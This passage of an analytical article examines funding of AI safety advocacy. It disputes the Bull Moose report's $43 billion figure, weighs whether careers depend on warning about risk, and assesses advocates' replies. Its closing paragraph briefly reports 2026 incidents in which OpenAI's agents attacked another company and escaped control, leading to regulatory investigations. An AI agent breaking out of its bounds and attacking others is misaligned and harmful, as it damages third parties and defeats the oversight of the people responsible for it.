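or about 14% of Bull Moose's total. Longterm Wiki's older estimate, that 12% of Coefficient's giving went to AI safety, would reduce this to about $470 million, or 8%. Neither figure includes other donors' spending on AI safety, and much of the money went to laboratory research that has little to do with Washington.

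Another $611 million is political giving. This includes donations by Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who publicly defended Anthropic against Sacks (Fortune, 2025). Both supported Democrats long before AI was an election issue. If the grants and political gifts don't overlap, the summary leaves about $1.4 billion unexplained. Bull Moose also uses the 99.8% figure for two different things. In the summary, it is the Democratic share of the whole $611 million, while Buzzetti applies it only to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees.

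Most of the $43 billion in the report's title hasn't been spent. Bull Moose's total includes $37.8 billion in future giving, the same amount Transformer estimated the Anthropic founders' charitable pledges were worth at the company's February 2026 valuation. The founders can change their minds, and they may give most of the money to causes unrelated to AI.

*The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, points out that Bull Moose itself shares an address and has financial connections with a conservative institute close to Trump. Those ties are worth knowing about, but they don't make the total wrong, just as Coefficient's grants don't make Redwood's findings wrong. The total is misleading because it counts money for bed nets as political spending.

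### Careers that depend on the risk

Andreessen's 2023 essay also argued that people with no connection to an AI company are probably bootleggers too if a university or think tank pays them to warn about AI. Funding can favor such warnings without any conspiracy. An analyst at an AI safety group who decides the danger is small may have to find a new job, and colleagues who still believe in it will stay and train the next analysts.

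There is little direct evidence that this funding has distorted research. The most specific is Nancy Connell's disputed claim that there was pressure at Johns Hopkins to make biosecurity problems sound catastrophic. The evidence against distortion includes RAND's publication of its reassuring result on chatbots and biological attacks. In 2025 METR also published an experiment in which experienced programmers worked about a fifth slower with AI tools, a result that did little to support the case that AI was becoming dangerously capable.

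Advocates also point to people who lost money by speaking out. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares. Thezvi reports that Robert O'Callahan, who worked on AI chips at Google, enjoyed his job but resigned because he thought AI was moving too fast. Their choices are good evidence of their sincerity, but not much evidence about people who have spent their whole careers at AI safety nonprofits.

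Every expert profession has a similar incentive, since few people would pay a seismologist who thought earthquakes were harmless. But earthquakes happen often enough for others to check a seismologist's forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in the same way, so a mistaken belief could last much longer. The best substitute is to check advocates' predictions about smaller events. Berger thinks recent incidents have proved his colleagues right, and the attack on Hugging Face does resemble what many of them had warned about. But he has reason to remember the successes, and a fair test would also have to count failed predictions.

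### What the general replies answer

Advocates often reply that the AI industry spends heavily too. Build American AI, the nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, has paid influencers to warn about Chinese AI, with offers of $5,000 per TikTok video. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes how two journalists and researchers connected it to two X accounts, one mocking "doomers" and the other posing as a violent opponent of AI. This refutes the idea that safety groups are unusually secretive or face no organised opposition. It doesn't show that safety groups serve the public, because two special interests can oppose each other. Safety and populist super PACs also outspent their pro-industry rivals in the 2026 federal elections.

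Public support is a better reply. Mowshowitz cites a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, and the pollster David Shor found that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action even after hearing about competition from China. So unlike Olson's five companies, AI safety advocates are not pushing something the public opposes. But voters ranked AI near the middle of a long list of issues, and few are likely to have a view on who should license auditors. Organised groups can therefore shape the details of policies that the public supports but doesn't follow closely.

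Some advocates are the companies' fiercest opponents. MIRI and PauseAI want to stop the work that makes Anthropic valuable, so the charge that they serve its interests makes little sense. The better-funded groups may still be the ones the companies can tolerate. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer. Coefficient could also have doubted that her approach would work.

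The incidents of 2026 are the strongest evidence against the claim that advocates invented the danger. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to wish they hadn't. People far outside effective altruism took the attack seriously. The Federal Trade Commission, under a president who calls the advocates' warnings a hoax, opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. Investigators can establish how the agents got out and whether anyone broke the law, but not whether a future system could threaten human survival or whether Congress should respond with audits, licences or a halt. On those last two questions, lawmakers still depend heavily on advice from people who work for AI companies or for the donors described here.
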